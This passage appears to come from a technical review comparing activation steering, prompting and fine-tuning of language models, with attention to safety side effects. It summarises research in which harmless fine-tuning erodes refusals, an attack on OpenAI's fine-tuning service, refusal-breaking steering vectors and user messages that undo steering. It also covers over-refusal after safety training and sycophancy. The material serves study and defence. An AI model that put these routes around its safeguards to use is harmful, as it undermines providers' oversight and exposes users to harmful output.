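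Qi and colleagues suggest two causes for the accidental damage. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what earlier training taught. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, which training on helpful answers alone could tip towards helpfulness. The quantity that fine-tuning minimises makes both easy to understand. For training requests $x_i$ with target answers $a_i$, it looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

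$$-\sum_i \ln P(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This sum includes no harmful requests, so nothing penalises a change that stops the model from refusing them. A drop in refusals would also fit the idea that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, because training on helpful answers teaches the model to begin by complying.

Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful responses fell from 31.8 per cent to 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 per cent respectively, still about four times the original 5.5 per cent. They did not test training methods that penalise departures from the original model, which might do better. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, so a careless developer could do more harm than the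 table shows.

Two earlier results allow a comparison with steering on the same Llama 2 model. In the audit of ordinary trait vectors, steering changed the model's attack success rate on plain requests by an average of 1.5 points, much less than a pass of harmless fine-tuning did. But the vector for JSON output in *Steering Externalities* raised the rate from 0 to 11.5 per cent, about as much as training on Dolly. The requests and judges differed, so only large gaps between these figures are informative. On this model, a typical trait vector seems safer than routine fine-tuning, but an unlucky choice of vector seems about as harmful.

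Steering and fine-tuning also fail in a similar way. Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models still performed well on harmless tasks, just as the larger Qwen models in the audit kept their MMLU scores while answering more harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that in four of their six models, both training on insecure code and steering with a vector derived from it raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

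### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Forgetting can reduce capability as well as safety, and several papers compare steering with fine-tuning. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) used different numbers of TruthfulQA examples to build a steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B or to fine-tune the model with LoRA. The steering method applies the vector to the attention queries and adjusts it to disturb the model's attention less. Steering improved truthfulness more than LoRA at every dataset size. The LoRA model's average score on four unrelated benchmarks fell steadily as the number of examples grew, while the steered model stayed close to its original scores.

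*CorrSteer* (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features chosen to improve its MMLU score, and counted how many answers changed. Steering changed 879 answers and fine-tuning 2,724, for about the same final accuracy. Of the answers that steering changed, 21 per cent went from right to wrong, and the share for fine-tuning was about double. Steering therefore turned roughly 180 answers from right to wrong and fine-tuning roughly 1,100, a difference that an accuracy score alone would not show. CAA did not have this advantage, and the side effects of feature steering were larger on tasks with longer answers.

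These comparisons are less fair than they look. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on the data used to build its steering vectors, but only on the examples of wanted behaviour, whereas the vectors came from both wanted and unwanted examples. Full fine-tuning for safety made the models refuse harmless requests and sharply lowered their benchmark scores, particularly in Mistral 7B, while the smallest possible form of LoRA had almost no effect. Training only on refusals doesn't teach a model when it should answer.

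Small datasets also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. With 24 labelled examples per concept, LoRA raised SteerScope's three-part score on the larger Gemma by only 0.09, against 0.91 for A-PSR and 1.06 for prompting, which needs no examples. LoRA trains only on the examples that express the concept, and it gained 0.69 in the separate English test, where it had all 72 of these. Results from a few dozen examples may not apply to a developer who has thousands of good ones.

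### Changing the weights more carefully

Sun and colleagues' main result is awkward for anyone who thinks that frozen weights are what protects a model. They turn steering vectors into small permanent edits and find that these do less collateral damage than steering at run time. For each attention head and feed-forward neuron, with output weights $W_i$, they calculate how closely its average output lines up with the steering vector $v$. This is a cosine, $g_i$. They then change the weights by

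$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^{\top} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\,0)}{c}$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The vector $\hat k_i$ picks out the inputs on which the component already writes along $v$, so the edit acts mostly on those. The threshold $\tau$ leaves weakly related components alone, and $c$ controls the overall size of the edits. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, a component with a cosine of 0.3 gets a $\lambda$ of 0.4, one at −0.2 gets −0.2, and one at 0.05 gets no edit at all.

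At equal benchmark performance, the edited models beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2 per cent on safety and 9.8 per cent on truthfulness. CAA came close to matching the edits for safety in Mistral 7B, but not on the other targets. When Sun and colleagues removed the threshold, so that every component changed, Llama 3 8B scored zero on all three benchmarks. Editing a model's weights can therefore do less damage than steering or make it fail completely on benchmarks, depending on how selective the edit is.

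Even the selective edit made the model worse at arithmetic. In Mistral 7B, the version chosen for safety refused 73 per cent of the attacks but scored 13 per cent on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark. A version that edited equally few components, all by the same amount, refused 60 per cent and scored 32 per cent. The average over three benchmarks partly hides this large difference in arithmetic.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the idea of contrast pairs to fine-tuning. The method fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtracts the second change in weights from the first. This should largely cancel whatever the two trainings share, such as the subject or format of the examples. Adding a multiple of the difference to the original weights strengthens or weakens the behaviour. The paper reports that this often generalises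 further than activation steering, for instance when changing sycophancy.

### Steering while the model trains

A developer can also combine steering with fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits that Chen and colleagues built with a contrastive procedure. If fine-tuning has made a model more sycophantic, the developer can subtract the sycophancy vector whenever the model runs. The developer can instead add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative training. This works because the vector already supplies the sycophancy found in the training data, so the weights do not have to learn it.

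Suppose the training answers are 3 units more sycophantic than the model's own. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add those 3 units, and subtracting 3 at run time returns the model to its original level. With preventative training, the vector adds the 3 units while the model trains, so the weights don't learn to add them, and the model is at its original level once the vector is removed.

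The results differ on other inputs. On an exam question, ordinary fine-tuning may have moved the model by only 1 unit, so subtracting 3 leaves it at −2. A preventatively trained model runs without a controller, and its weights never learned the trait, so it should stay near 0. This is a reason to expect preventative training to do less damage to unrelated abilities. But if the vector also makes answers more formal, training may shift the weights toward less formal answers to compensate, and that shift would remain after the developer removes the vector. The fine-tuning could still weaken refusals for the reasons Qi and colleagues give, so the finished model needs the same safety tests as any other fine-tuned model.

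### Adjustable strength

The usual argument for steering over prompting is that a steering vector has an adjustable strength. A developer can ask for slightly less flattery by changing one number, while rewording a prompt like "be a little less flattering" has unpredictable effects.

However, the strength setting is less dependable than a volume control. When models wrote their own answers, steering in either direction with Raj's hallucination vectors increased hallucination. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of persona vectors in two models, argues that a slider is the wrong picture. Some traits are already part of a model's default behaviour, others respond to steering, and for some the standard procedure cannot find a direction at all. When the audit combined two traits, they interfered destructively only if both responded to steering. One drawback of increasing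 the strength is more predictable. *AxBench* found that, for every method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as strength increased.

Other methods besides activation steering have adjustable strength. The formula by Xu and colleagues has a multiplier for changes to weights as well as activations, so a developer can scale a LoRA update up or down. Dong and colleagues' method, which contrasts two system prompts, also has a strength setting. SteerScope tested steering at a range of strengths, but tested its prompts, LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one strength each.

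Computation at run time is rarely the deciding factor in choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) estimates that LoRA takes 32 to 512 times as much computation as adding a steering vector, if the developer keeps the LoRA matrices separate to switch them on and off. Even 512 times as much is only about 1 per cent of the computation in a layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, and merging the matrices into the weights removes the extra computation. A prompt takes up input space in every conversation. Steering at run time needs little computation, but Sun and colleagues point out that it does not fit easily into software optimised for running unmodified models.

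### Who can reach the controls

A steering vector adds no instruction to the conversation for a user to read, quote or argue with. Steering can also counteract written instructions. In Herbster and colleagues' work, honesty steering overcame much of the effect of a system prompt that told the model to deceive.

But a user's words still change the activations that the controller adds its vector to. Suppose a model behaves as the developer wants when one coordinate of its activations is above 2, and steering raises that coordinate from 0 to 3. A message that lowers it by 1.5 brings it down to 1.5 and undoes the effect, even if the user doesn't know about the controller. The user has no written instruction to contradict, but can still find such a message by trial and error.

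An auditor can read a system prompt to see what the developer asked for, but a steering vector contains no text, so the auditor has to run tests to find out what it does. For closed models, the company decides who can run those tests. A business that builds on a closed model can usually write a prompt, and sometimes upload data for fine-tuning as Qi and colleagues did, but it cannot add a vector unless the provider offers that service. If the provider steers the model itself, customers may see their product's behaviour change without being able to inspect the cause or turn it off.

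Restricting access protects against some attacks. Korznikov and colleagues built vectors that break refusals, but only someone who can write to the model's activations can use such vectors. Hiding the weights is not enough if customers can still change them, as Qi and colleagues showed with an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A provider that let customers steer its model would have to screen their vectors, which may be harder than screening training data because people can't read a vector.
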